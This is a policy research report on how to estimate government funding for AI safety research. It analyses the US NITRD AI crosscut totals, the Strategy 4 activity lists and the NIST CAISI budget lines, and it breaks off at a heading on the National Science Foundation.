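An estimate of AI safety funding based only on civil research budgets leaves out everything a defence ministry pays for, and the defence line helps an analyst judge how much that might be. CEIC's *Germany Government Budgets for Research and Development*, which republishes OECD data, puts the civil share of Germany's GBARD at 95.8 percent in 2023, leaving about 4 percent for defence. In the UK, the Ministry of Defence accounted for £3.1 billion, or about 15 percent, of the £20.4 billion of public research spending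 that the ONS reports for 2024. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the British one comes from the survey and covers the ministry's spending, including any civil research it pays for. Neither figure shows how much of the defence money goes to AI. If defence ministries spend a larger share of their research money on AI than civil funders do, an estimate based on civil budgets would miss more than these percentages suggest.

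## Reading the US government's AI research totals

GBARD has no total for AI research, but the US government has published one for every budget since fiscal 2020. It comes from the NITRD crosscut, which has 12 areas. The latest edition is NITRD's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (May 2026), and its AI total needs careful interpretation.

### How AI entered the crosscut

NITRD dates from the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991, which requires a yearly report to Congress. In February 2019, President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which called for a standard way of counting federal AI research. NITRD responded by creating an AI category and working out with agencies how much AI research they reported under the other categories. The first figures came with the fiscal 2020 budget request. Federal Budget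 IQ (2019), a budget analysis service, put the total for nondefence agencies at $973.5 million.

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 then wrote the reporting into law and extended it to the National AI Research Institutes, research centres that the NSF and other agencies fund. NITRD's *Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) therefore has a separate table for the institutes, which lists $69.0 million for 2024. The 2026 edition links to an NSF web page instead of giving the amounts.

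The early totals leave out defence. NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard*, an older official page, gives a nondefence request of $1.5 billion for fiscal 2021. The recent totals include the Defense Department and its research agency DARPA, which together account for $636.1 million of the 2026 request. Comparing the early total of $973.5 million with the latest one therefore overstates the growth. NITRD's website describes its totals as nondefence, but the $3,316.1 million it gives for fiscal 2025 includes defence spending.

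The totals exclude classified programmes, as Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* points out. They also exclude IARPA, the intelligence services' research agency, which takes part in NITRD but has no row in the tables. The omission of IARPA matters for safety because it works with the standards agency NIST on TrojAI, a programme to detect hidden attacks planted in AI systems.

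The AI total combines spending in the AI area, which covers work whose main emphasis is AI, with the AI share of work that agencies report under the other 11 areas. Suppose the NSF funds two $1 million projects on getting an autonomous system to accept a shutdown command. One studies a software agent. NITRD puts autonomous systems with no physical body under AI, so the whole $1 million goes in the AI area. The other studies a drone, so the NSF reports it under robotics. For 2026, the NSF counts half of its robotics money as AI research, so this project would add $500,000 to the AI total. Both projects are safety research in the narrow sense, but a reader couldn't identify either one from the tables.

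### The totals for 2024 to 2026

NITRD reports the two parts in separate tables and gives their sum only for 2026. This table adds them for all three years, in millions of dollars.

| | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request | Part of 2026 reported under other areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 1,270.1 | 1,264.9 | 748.2 | 576.3 |
| NSF | 824.9 | 890.1 | 516.7 | 104.7 |
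| Energy, without its nuclear weapons agency | 407.5 | 560.2 | 448.6 | 135.3 |
| Defense, without DARPA | 483.3 | 530.6 | 394.3 | 54.0 |
| DARPA | 322.3 | 323.9 | 241.8 | 0 |
| Agriculture | 108.8 | 111.1 | 99.3 | 7.3 |
| National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | 60.0 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 0 |
| NIST | 52.2 | 55.5 | 54.1 | 6.3 |
| Veterans Affairs | 47.0 | 49.0 | 51.0 | 0 |
| ARPA-H (health research agency) | 135.6 | 158.2 | 50.1 | 42.3 |
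| Homeland Security | 33.6 | 41.6 | 43.6 | 34.9 |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 86.3 | 38.3 | 36.4 | 0 |
| All others | 79.8 | 82.7 | 56.6 | 27.8 |
| **AI area** | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 | |
| **AI share of other areas** | 1,674.3 | 1,833.9 | 988.8 | |
| **Total** | 3,911.3 | 4,191.3 | 2,822.8 | 988.8 |

The rows do not add up exactly because of rounding. The 2026 edition lists the Defense Department under its new name, the Department of War.

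The NIH accounts for $576.3 million of the $988.8 million under other areas, or 58 percent. More than half of the NIH amount, $323.2 million, is a share of its work on managing and analysing large datasets. A large part of what the government calls AI research is therefore medical computing, which is a poor comparison for safety research. An analyst comparing safety funding with work on AI itself would do better to use only the AI area, $1,834.0 million for 2026, and to state that choice.

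The amounts under other areas are also less precise than their decimal places suggest. In each year from 2024 to 2026, the NIH counted 40.3 percent of its large-dataset work and 37.7 percent of its research on human interaction with computers as AI. NITRD doesn't explain the method, but the constant shares suggest that the NIH applies a fixed percentage to each area instead of counting projects each year. If so, a cut to the NIH's large-dataset budget would appear as a cut to AI research even if its AI projects lost no money.

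The NSF's shares are mostly round numbers. It counted 40 percent of its human-interaction research, 30 percent of its data research and 20 percent of its work on networked physical systems as AI in each year. The share for software quality doubled from 10 to 20 percent between 2024 and 2025, and the share for robotics went from 50 percent to 40 and back to 50. The NSF's AI figure for other areas rose from $274.9 million in 2024 to $340.7 million in 2025 because the percentages changed. At the 2024 percentages, it would have fallen slightly to about $271 million.

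### The word "safety" in the definition

Agencies collected the fiscal 2026 figures under a definition of AI research that includes "ensuring safety and security" and "ethical, legal, and societal implications". The NITRD definition for fiscal 2025 and the 2024 edition use the same wording for AI.

NITRD's description of the AI area, published in May 2026, no longer uses the word "safety" and refers instead to "AI security and resilience". Under that heading, NITRD lists research to strengthen "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems", which is still safety research in the narrow sense. The heading also covers defence against cyberattacks that use AI, and protection against data leaks and manipulated models.

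Other parts of the description touch on safety. NITRD mentions making AI more robust under next-generation research, reducing the risks of AI under human–AI collaboration, and evaluation under standards and benchmarks. Even if an agency published its spending under each heading, an analyst would still have to separate interpretability from network defence, and tests for dangerous capabilities from tests that help companies sell a product.

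NITRD attaches no dollar amount to either wording. The change in wording is not evidence of a cut to safety research, because agencies sorted their money under the older text. The mention of interpretability also doesn't show that funding for it rose, because nobody published an amount before or after the change.

NITRD can report a subject separately within a larger research area. Advanced wireless research, for example, is a formal subdivision of the communications area, and the 2026 edition has a table showing the $173.6 million requested for it, by agency. The AI area has no such subdivision. NITRD periodically reviews the areas and changes them to reflect new technologies and the administration's priorities, so it could add one without a new law.

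### Safety work outside the AI area

Agencies report some safety research under areas other than AI, and four of those areas are the most likely to include it. The amounts are from the 2026 request, in millions of dollars.

| Area | Whole area | Counted as AI | Safety-related work in NITRD's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 502.9 | 65.6 | Resilient and secure AI |
| Robotics and autonomous systems | 278.7 | 26.3 | Physical safety and reliability of autonomous machines |
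| Software productivity and quality | 178.3 | 53.6 | Software assurance; fault-tolerant software |
| Networked physical systems | 91.5 | 13.1 | Assured autonomy; safety-critical control systems |

The amounts counted as AI total $158.6 million. Probably little of this is safety research in the narrow sense. The NIH accounts for $46.4 million of the $53.6 million under software quality, and without the NIH the four areas together have about $101 million of AI research. If agencies counted AI consistently, that would be an upper limit on the safety work hidden there.

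US agencies don't appear to count AI research the same way. For 2026, the NSF counts half of its robotics research as AI, the Defense Department about 1 percent ($2.4 million of $197.0 million) and NASA none. In cybersecurity, the Department of Homeland Security counts $31.0 million of $37.0 million as AI, while DARPA counts none of its $195.6 million. The agencies fund different work, so some of the gap may be real. But it is hard to believe that NASA's robotics research involves no AI, since some of its robots have to find their own way on other planets.

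A reader who looks only at the AI area would miss most of Homeland Security's AI research. The department has $8.7 million there and more than three times as much AI research under cybersecurity. NITRD's 2024 edition partly explains why. Of the increase the department requested for cybersecurity in fiscal 2025, $16 million was for "AI security and assurance", software assurance, data security and privacy. NITRD doesn't break down that sum.

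The 2024 edition has several such clues because it explained every agency's changes of more than $10 million. The NNSA, which looks after the US nuclear weapons stockpile, requested an extra $30.0 million, mainly for computing infrastructure to test open-source and commercial AI systems for dangers in areas such as critical infrastructure and physical security. This is the closest the crosscut comes to a figure for narrow-sense safety work, though it pays for computers as well as testing and was only a request. The rest of the Energy Department requested $28.8 million more in the AI area, but that one figure covers trustworthy AI, privacy technology, computational science and graduate fellowships.

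GARD, a DARPA programme on protecting AI from deceptive inputs, shows how safety money can drop out of the government's AI research total. In explaining DARPA's fiscal 2025 request, NITRD listed the end of GARD as a reason for lower amounts in both the AI area and the large-dataset area. DARPA had not reported any of its large-dataset money as AI research, so the total leaves out whatever GARD received under that area, even though the whole programme was AI research.

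The 2024 edition also lists many safety activities without giving amounts, including a Department of Health and Human Services task force on AI and biological, chemical and nuclear threats. An appendix sorts the programmes by the goals of the working groups, one of which is the safety and security of AI systems. The 2026 edition has neither the appendix nor the explanations by agency. It is 22 pages long and has one paragraph on why the amounts changed.

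### Late figures and mixed stages

The President sent Congress the fiscal 2026 budget on 2 May 2025, and the NITRD supplement to it appeared a year later, seven months into the fiscal year. By then agencies had moved on to the next budget. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), for example, is dated 3 April 2026. Older supplements came out sooner. NITRD's *Supplement to the President's FY2019 Budget* (2018) appeared two months before its fiscal year began, the *Supplement to the President's Budget FY2018* (2017) in the first month of its fiscal year, and the fiscal 2025 edition in the second month. In April 2026, the latest final figures available were for fiscal 2023.

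The delay also means that the 2026 column, which gives the President's request, was already out of date when the table was published. Congress had by then given the NSF more than twice what the President asked for. The table appears to show AI research funding falling by a third in one year, from $4,191.3 million to $2,822.8 million, with the NIH and the NSF accounting for about two thirds of the drop.

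NITRD says the falls across nearly all areas are mainly because agencies are looking for savings, and because final amounts in high-priority fields tend to exceed requests as agencies end up funding more proposals. If the second reason is right, part of the fall comes from comparing a request with a figure that is not a request.

Comparing one request with another avoids this problem. The request for fiscal 2026 is 15 percent lower than the 2025 request of $3,316.1 million, but the two figures come from different editions, and agencies seem to have counted AI more generously in the later one.

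The totals also leave out later announcements, such as the government's July 2026 pledge of $5 billion for AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). If a future edition includes that money, the total may rise a great deal without any added safety research, since using AI to do science is not research on making AI safe.

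Anyone searching for the next edition should try "superintelligence" and "SI" as well as "artificial intelligence", because on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to use the new terms instead. NITRD's AI working group is now the Super Intelligence R&D group, and its web page links to an "SI R&D" dashboard of federal investments. The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, so the new name alone should not change what agencies count. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that agencies have followed the order unevenly, so a search for only one of the terms will miss documents.

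### The revised total for 2024

In November 2024, NITRD put AI research for fiscal 2024 at $2,977.5 million, plus $35.7 million of supplemental money, which Congress grants outside the regular appropriations. The 2026 edition gives $3,911.3 million for the same year, including supplemental money, which is $898.1 million, or 30 percent, more than the two earlier figures combined. The next table, in millions of dollars, adds the supplemental money to the earlier figures so that the columns are comparable.

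| | November 2024 edition | May 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 602.6 | 824.9 | +222.3 |
| Energy, without the NNSA | 193.4 | 407.5 | +214.1 |
| NIH | 1,060.2 | 1,270.1 | +209.9 |
| Defense, without DARPA | 388.6 | 483.3 | +94.7 |
| ARPA-H | 50.6 | 135.6 | +85.0 |
| FDA | 43.5 | 86.3 | +42.8 |
| Veterans Affairs | 10.0 | 47.0 | +37.0 |
| NNSA | 28.0 | 60.0 | +32.0 |
| DARPA | 346.6 | 322.3 | −24.3 |
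| Agriculture | 138.1 | 108.8 | −29.3 |
| All others | 151.6 | 165.5 | +13.9 |
| **Total** | 3,013.2 | 3,911.3 | +898.1 |

The NSF, the Energy Department and the NIH account for 72 percent of the increase, but its source differed by agency. About two thirds of the NSF's increase was in its AI area, which grew from $400.1 million to $550.0 million. The AI area contributed a little over half of the Energy Department's increase. The NIH's AI area shrank slightly, and its whole increase came from other work that it counted as AI. The NIH counted 30.5 percent of its large-dataset research as AI in the earlier edition and 40.3 percent in the later one, a change that alone adds about $130 million.

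Part of the FDA's increase comes from $47.5 million of supplemental money that NITRD listed under 2023 in the earlier edition and now includes in the agency's 2024 figure.

Larger agency budgets explain only part of the revision. The 2024 total for all computing research in the crosscut rose by $666.1 million between the editions, less than the rise in AI research, so the amount not counted as AI fell by $232 million. Money also moved between areas that have little to do with AI. The Energy Department's 2024 figure for developing new high-capability computing fell from $525.6 million to $167.1 million, while its figure for running and using such computers rose from $417.9 million to $754.7 million.

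The earlier edition used enacted appropriations for 2024 and the later one uses final budget authority, but NITRD doesn't say how much of the revision this explains. Its paragraph on changes covers only 2025 to 2026. Anyone who needs the reason would have to ask the agencies, starting with the three largest.

People still quote the old figure. In September 2024 SCSP (2024), a technology policy think tank, wrote that the United States spent "roughly $3 billion" a year on AI research, far short of the $32 billion that a national commission on AI had recommended. That matched the official figures of the time, by which 2024 spending was about 9 percent of the target. On the revised count, it was about 12 percent. The revision also changes safety's share of the total. If an analyst found $30 million of narrow-sense safety research in fiscal 2024, it would be 1.0 percent of the federal AI research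 total in the 2024 edition and 0.8 percent of the total in the 2026 edition, so a percentage like this needs the edition's date beside it.

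## Matching the US safety research strategy to budget figures

The federal AI total has no line for safety, but the government's National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan treats safety as a separate research area. All three versions of the plan (2016, 2019 and 2023) sort research into numbered strategies, and Strategy 4 concerns the safety and security of AI systems. If agencies reported their spending by strategy, the amount for Strategy 4 would be the closest thing to an official US figure for safety research. Agencies report their activities by strategy, but not the amounts they spend.

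### What Strategy 4 covers

In the 2016 plan, NITRD gave four reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe: the systems work in settings too varied to test fully, they may keep learning after release, their programmed goals may differ from what the programmers meant, and their users affect how well they perform. NITRD called for research on explainability, trust, verification, defence against attacks, and "long-term AI safety and value-alignment".

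The long-term part of the strategy is the most specific, and the work it describes is all safety research in the narrow sense. NITRD considered that software might one day rewrite itself, and it wanted ways to check such a system against its designers' original goals, confine it during evaluation, infer what users value, and give it values that provably survive self-modification.

In 2019 officials kept that text almost unchanged and added a new passage before it that was mostly about attacks. By then researchers had shown that attackers could fool a model with altered inputs, corrupt its training data or extract private information from it, and officials wrote that technical solutions remained elusive.

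Officials rewrote the safety and security chapter for the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*, although NITRD notes that they had judged the 2019 strategies broadly valid. The new chapter has two parts. "Building Safe AI" covers mathematical proofs of how a system will behave, tests of large systems with many components, and tools that let outside researchers analyse very large models. "Securing AI" covers attacks and weaknesses in the software used to build AI.

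The 2023 chapter is more explicit than the 2016 one about the dangers but vaguer about the research. The White House named specification gaming, in which a system meets a numerical target without doing the intended task, and the "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence. It said these risks need more research but dropped the 2016 list of methods. Explainability had its own heading in 2016 but appears in the 2023 chapter only in a mention of the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

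A total for Strategy 4 would not match either the broad or the narrow sense of AI safety research. It would include work on bias, which belongs only to the broad sense, and a good deal of security work. It would also leave out some narrow-sense research, because the 2023 plan puts work against malicious uses of AI, such as deepfakes, under Strategy 3, which covers ethical, legal and societal implications.

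### What agencies report under Strategy 4

Officials say that federal work is "aligned" with the strategies. The National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024) makes this claim about programmes and activities, not about accounting. Its table of 21 agencies and nine strategies has an X wherever an agency makes "some level of effort", so an agency would get the same X for a single workshop as for a $100 million programme. Eleven agencies have an X for Strategy 4.

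The chapter on Strategy 4 describes the work of those 11 agencies, which varies widely, without giving any amounts. The report has a chart of federal AI spending from fiscal 2018 to 2024, but the only breakdown is between spending in the AI area and the AI share of other areas.

| Activity under Strategy 4 | Agency | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems: AI designs backed by rigorous evidence of safety | NSF, with two philanthropic funders | Narrow sense |
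| Contest to detect hidden behaviour in models trained on contaminated data (TrojAI) | NIST, for IARPA | Narrow sense |
| Tool for testing the robustness of image classifiers | Defense | Narrow sense |
| Privacy technology for learning from shared data | Energy | Broad sense only |
| AI that warns a landing aircraft of objects near the runway | DARPA | Mainly AI used to make flying safer, though the programme is about assuring autonomous systems |
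| Request for comments on AI accountability, with 1,476 replies | NTIA, the telecommunications policy agency | Policy consultation, probably not research |

Even the narrow-sense rows would be hard to add up. The philanthropies Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures are partners in the NSF programme, so its full size may overstate the federal contribution. The federal AI total also leaves out whatever IARPA spends on the TrojAI contest.

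Four months after the progress report, the Council published a list of agency activities for fiscal 2025 in an appendix to the *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024). The AI part of the list is arranged by the nine strategies. It has 17 entries under Strategy 4 but gives no funding amount for any of them. They include work on defending aircraft networks against false GPS signals, two transport centres that study automated vehicles, and an assurance framework for an autonomous Apache helicopter. The entry for a navigation project repeats the Apache description word for word, apparently by mistake, so readers can't tell what the navigation project does.

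The Council's sorting changed between the two documents. In July 2024 it put NIST's AI Safety Institute under Strategy 4, and in November it put the institute under Strategy 3 and Strategy 8, on public-private partnerships. The nuclear weapons agency's work on a mathematical foundation for verifying AI moved from Strategy 4 to Strategy 3. The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, perhaps the clearest case of narrow-sense research in the July report, is not among the 17 entries. The Transportation Department had no mark for Strategy 4 in July but runs two of the programmes listed under it in November.

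Some of these changes may be real, because the progress report covers the past four years and the November list covers the year ahead. But the safety institute was a new body with the same purpose in both months, so its move probably reflects a different judgement by whoever filled in the form.

Several narrow-sense projects in the November list are under strategies other than Strategy 4, so an analyst who read only the Strategy 4 entries would miss them. NIST's research on explainable and interpretable AI is under Strategy 3. Its guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, are under Strategy 5, on shared datasets and testing environments. Its benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm are under Strategy 6, on standards and evaluation.

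The two documents are still useful for finding programme names to look up in agency budgets. The Council warns that the progress report omits some smaller, cross-sector and classified work, and points to an online repository with more details on federal AI research programmes.

### Why the money cannot be carried across

The crosscut and the plan cover largely the same subjects. In the fiscal 2025 supplement, the definition of the AI area covers the subjects of Strategies 1 to 6 in order: fundamental research, human–AI collaboration, ethical and legal implications, safety and security, datasets and testing environments, and standards. But agencies report a single amount for the whole area.

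A hypothetical agency with three AI projects shows the problem. It spends $4 million testing whether AI agents obey a command to stop, and reports this under AI. The tests serve Strategy 4 and, because they produce a benchmark, Strategy 6. The agency spends $6 million protecting shared training data from tampering, which serves Strategies 4 and 5, and reports this under cybersecurity. It spends the remaining $5 million on a robot that learns new tasks, which serves Strategy 1, and reports this under robotics.

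| Millions of dollars | AI area | Cybersecurity area | Robotics area | Total for strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1: fundamental research | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| Strategy 4: safety and security | 4 | 6 | – | 10 |
| Strategy 5: datasets and testing environments | – | 6 | – | 6 |
| Strategy 6: standards and benchmarks | 4 | – | – | 4 |
| **Amount the agency reports** | **4** | **6** | **5** | **15** |

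NITRD publishes only the bottom row, from which readers cannot work out that Strategy 4 received $10 million. If the agency moved the $6 million to AI that detects intruders in computer networks, the bottom row would stay the same but Strategy 4 would fall to $4 million. The last column adds up to $25 million because two projects count twice, so even if NITRD published strategy totals, readers could not simply add them to get total spending.

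Real programmes overlap in the same way. The November list places a joint NSF, NIST and Transportation Department programme on sharing data privately under Strategy 4, Strategy 5 and computer networking, but doesn't show which area the money is reported under. The NSF's Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace programme appears under both Strategy 4 and networking. The Council calls it one of the NSF's largest programmes and says it is not specific to AI. If the NSF counted all of it towards Strategy 4, spending on ordinary cybersecurity could far exceed spending on AI safety in that total.

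About a third of the AI total requested for 2026 is outside the AI area. The Council sorts activities in the other areas by the goals of other working groups, such as those on networking and cybersecurity. This money is not assigned to any AI strategy unless the same programme also appears in the AI part of the list.

The number of entries under a strategy does not measure its funding. The list has about 40 entries under Strategy 1 and 17 under Strategy 4, but one entry may be a core NSF programme that supports researchers across the country, while another may be a single wargaming tool.

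### The strategic plan still to come

The 2023 plan dates from the Biden administration. In July 2025 the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, according to the official page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. In the plan, the administration promised a new research and development strategic plan that would prioritise interpretability, control and robustness, and called for a defence-led research programme on these subjects, which a later section covers.

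More than a year later, on 20 August 2026, Stan (2026) wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House science office "still owes" an AI plan, presumably this one. The new plan does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. When it is, the first thing to check is whether it keeps Strategy 4, because a new set of strategies would break the link with the 2024 activity lists.

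While the plan was outstanding, the White House also released its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which guides federal research that supports national security. Stan reports that the strategy's 15 critical technology areas include AI and autonomy, which has 12 subfields. The strategy refers readers to a separate memorandum for budget priorities.

That memorandum, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), sets priorities for agencies' fiscal 2028 budgets. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Russell Vought, the director of OMB, signed the document, which is dated 21 July 2026. Its 14 pages do not mention research on AI safety, interpretability or the robustness of AI systems. The memorandum discusses AI mainly in connection with the Genesis Mission, a programme that aims to use AI to double the productivity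 of American research within a decade. The closest it comes to safety is a call for robots capable of "reliable operation in real-world environments".

The omission doesn't stop agencies from funding safety research. An agency could defend work on alignment theory as foundational mathematics and computer science, which the memorandum favours. It could also cite the instruction to prioritise research that industry is unlikely to do on its own. An official opposed to the funding could reply that AI companies already pay for interpretability research, and that Kratsios and Vought present the Genesis Mission as a way to avoid crowding areas of AI research that already have abundant private capital. The decision would depend on whether the proposed work differs from what the companies do.

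The memorandum does require one new breakdown. Agencies must state what percentage of their research portfolio is basic research, applied research or development, and name the programmes through which they will shift towards earlier-stage work. These percentages won't show how much of the portfolio is safety research, which can be any of the three. Agencies send their submissions to OMB in confidence, so outsiders may not see the percentages unless OMB publishes them.

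### The case for reporting by strategy

Reporting budgets by strategy would let Congress check whether spending matches the plan. In 2023 the White House wrote that "safety by design" must be an important part of the research portfolio, but no published figure shows whether it is. Agencies already sort their AI activities by strategy, so they would only need to attach an amount to each. Strategy 4 kept its title through three editions and two changes of president, so a series begun in 2016 could have run for eight years under one heading.

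Agencies can reply that one project often serves several strategies, and the Council's progress report does note cross-cutting activities. Assigning each project to one strategy would hide some safety work, while counting it under every strategy it serves would inflate the total. But NITRD already makes agencies choose one area for each activity, and choosing a main strategy would be no more arbitrary. Alternatively, agencies could count a project in full under each one, if NITRD labelled the amounts as overlapping and did not add them up.

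The other likely objection is cost. A programme manager would have to judge hundreds of grants, and someone would have to repeat the work every year. If the judgements were as unstable as the July and November lists suggest, the figures could be expensive and still unreliable. Reclassifying the safety institute alone could move a whole budget line from one strategy to another. Written rules with examples, like those NITRD has for its component areas, would reduce this instability but not eliminate it.

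Reporting by strategy may also be getting easier. Kratsios and Vought want agencies to compare their grants systematically with the unsolved problems in their fields and to keep "gap maps" of what is neglected. Agencies with at least $3 billion a year for R&D had until 19 October 2026 to submit action plans for this and other changes in practice. An agency that builds such a map has to sort its grants by problem, which is most of the work that reporting by strategy would require. It could then add up its grants on interpretability or control with little extra work, if its map included those problems.

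## Searching US agency budget requests and appropriations reports

No agency publishes its AI spending by strategy, so an analyst has to look for AI safety funding in each agency's budget papers. Civilian agencies and Congress produce these papers in roughly the same order every year. Defence research has separate budget papers, which the next section covers.

### The documents in order

| Source | Finest detail | Legal force |
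|---|---|---|
| Budget justification, from the agency | Budget lines and, for some increases, the jobs to be filled | None, since it is a proposal |
| House and Senate committee reports | Amounts and instructions for single programmes or offices | Not law |
| Appropriations act | Usually the account, occasionally a single purpose | Law |
| Joint explanatory statement, from House and Senate negotiators | As in the committee reports, but final | Not law, unless the act itself adopts an amount |
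| Spending plan, from the agency after enactment | Amounts by programme | Baseline against which the committees judge later changes |
| Award data, on USAspending.gov and agency websites | Single grants and contracts | Each award commits the government to pay |

The justification is the best place to start because it contains the agency's names for its work, which can be used to search the later documents. The two committee reports come next. An analyst needs both even after the joint statement appears, because the instructions in them usually still apply unless the joint statement changes them.

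Explanatory statements and joint explanatory statements are easy to confuse. For each fiscal 2027 bill that it released on 12 November 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) posted the bill text, an "explanatory statement" and a summary. That statement gives the views of one committee in one chamber, while a *joint* explanatory statement records what both chambers agreed. According to fedbudgetguy's guide to these documents, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, negotiators often publish the joint statement only in the Congressional Record. The summaries are of little use for a subject as narrow as safety. In its summary of the final fiscal 2026 bill, the committee mentioned AI only as one of several fields sharing $1.25 billion at the standards agency NIST.

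Agencies write spending plans after the appropriations act becomes law. The consultancy Strategic Partnerships reports that the fiscal 2026 act requires one from NIST, and NIST's budget calendar includes a period for the executive branch to review it. Agencies often send these plans to the appropriations committees without publishing them, so outsiders may first see the figures a year later, as a column in the next budget justification.

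Award data are the only source that covers individual projects, but they include only money that leaves the agency. They work well for the NSF, which gives most of its money to universities, and badly for an office that mainly pays its own staff.

### Why report language is weaker than a line in the act

Congress sometimes sets minimum spending levels in law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft fiscal 2027 bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), would give the International Trade Administration $590 million and reserve "not less than $16,400,000" of it for enforcing trade duties on Chinese goods. If Congress enacts that clause, officials will be legally required to spend at least that amount on enforcement.

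Congress handled NIST's AI work differently. The fiscal 2026 act funds NIST's research through one account of $1,249.2 million. The instruction to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI is in the joint statement, as Federal Budget IQ reports. If NIST had spent $40 million on AI and the rest on other research, it would have disregarded the committees' instruction without violating the act. The Supreme Court confirmed this principle in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). It ruled that, because the act in that case had appropriated only a lump sum, the Indian Health Service was free to close a programme for disabled children that committee reports had mentioned.

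Agencies rarely ignore such instructions, since the same committees write next year's budget. Committee members also take the wording seriously. The House Appropriations Committee's *Full Committee Votes* (2026) records a roll call on one member's proposal to include a single passage about tariffs in the report.

A dollar amount in a report can also have legal effects that an instruction without an amount does not. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* covers the bill that funds the NIH. For the purposes of the law on automatic budget cuts, it treats any item with a dollar amount in a report as a separate unit, like an item in the act. Agencies must show these units in a plan within 45 days, and the committee uses the plan as the baseline when agencies ask to move money.

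### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The clearest example of federal funding for AI safety is a small office at NIST, called the US AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The table shows its funding in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year and source | Amount for the centre | Larger line that contains it |
|---|---|---|
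| 2024 appropriation | 10 | – |
| 2025 continuing resolution | None given | 857.2 for NIST research |
| 2025, in NIST's later breakdown | None given | 51.0 for AI |
| 2026 act | None given | 1,249.2 for NIST research |
| 2026 joint statement | "Up to" 10 | "No less than" 55 for AI |
| 2026, in NIST's later breakdown | 11 | 56.0 for AI |
| 2027 request, budget justification | 27 | 73.0 for AI |
| 2027 request, NIST slides | 28 | – |
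| 2027 House bill, NIST's summary | None given | 725.4 for NIST laboratories |

The 2024 figure comes from *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a blog post by the company Granted AI, which gives the same amount for 2025. The 2024 figure can be checked against that year's joint statement. There is no joint statement for 2025 because Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution, which extends the previous year's funding without detailed appropriations. NIST's slides on its 2025 budget list six broad research areas and do not show AI separately. The centre's funding therefore can't be identified within the account that year, even though the office kept working.

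The centre was no easier to find in the following year's request. The contents list of NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) puts the agency's research under a single heading, "Laboratory Programs". The joint statement then gave the centre up to $10 million "to expand on" NIST's AI efforts, so NIST could have given it less, or nothing, and still followed the instruction.

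NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* has a line for AI, with figures going back to 2025. The centre's total appears in one sentence, where NIST adds a requested $16 million increase to an "existing base of $11 million". NIST doesn't explain why the base is $1 million above the ceiling in the joint statement. Its AI line for 2026 is also $1 million above the $55 million minimum, so NIST may have given the extra million to the centre.

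The justification gives $11 million both as the centre's existing budget and as the part of the new money meant for rapid testing of AI systems. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing, confuses the two by calling the testing money "a base". In June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gave the centre's requested total as $28 million, apparently by adding the $17.0 million growth of the whole AI line to the $11 million base. About $0.9 million of that growth is an inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work, so $27 million is the better figure.

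Much of the $27 million is for narrow-sense safety work, including tests for cyberattack, chemical and biological threats. But NIST also wants the centre to analyse Chinese models, assess the state of AI progress and promote AI "that protects free speech and American values". Some of the testing may also not count as research under the OECD's rules. With the increase, NIST plans to publish eight rapid evaluation reports in 2027 instead of four. The $27 million is therefore an upper limit for the centre's narrow-sense research. The other $46 million of the AI line pays for work elsewhere in NIST, such as guidelines and standards, and probably includes some safety research in both senses.

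Growth in an agency's AI funding can look very different depending on whether it is measured by appropriations or by obligations, the money the agency commits. NIST had $51.0 million for AI in 2025 but committed only $38.2 million, leaving a quarter uncommitted, compared with 2 to 3 percent for its quantum and biotechnology lines. It expected to commit $70.0 million in 2026, using money carried over. NIST's AI obligations would therefore grow by 83 percent in one year, while its AI appropriations grew by 10 percent.

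Award data would miss much of the centre's work. Of the $16.1 million increase, NIST expects to spend $5.1 million on salaries and benefits, $3.0 million on research contracts and only $0.8 million on grants. The justification describes the increase in detail, including two "senior cyber offense" specialists among the 34 new posts, but gives no similar breakdown of the existing $11 million.

Congress has not settled the 2027 amount. The House bill gives NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the $729.2 million requested, so a large increase for the centre would have to come from money for other research. A reader can look for the centre's amount in the NIST parts of House Report 119-652, which accompanies the House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), and of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies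 Appropriations Bill, 2027*. A temporary continuing resolution funds the government until 11 December 2026. If Congress extends it for the whole year, there may again be no joint statement.

### The National Science Foundation

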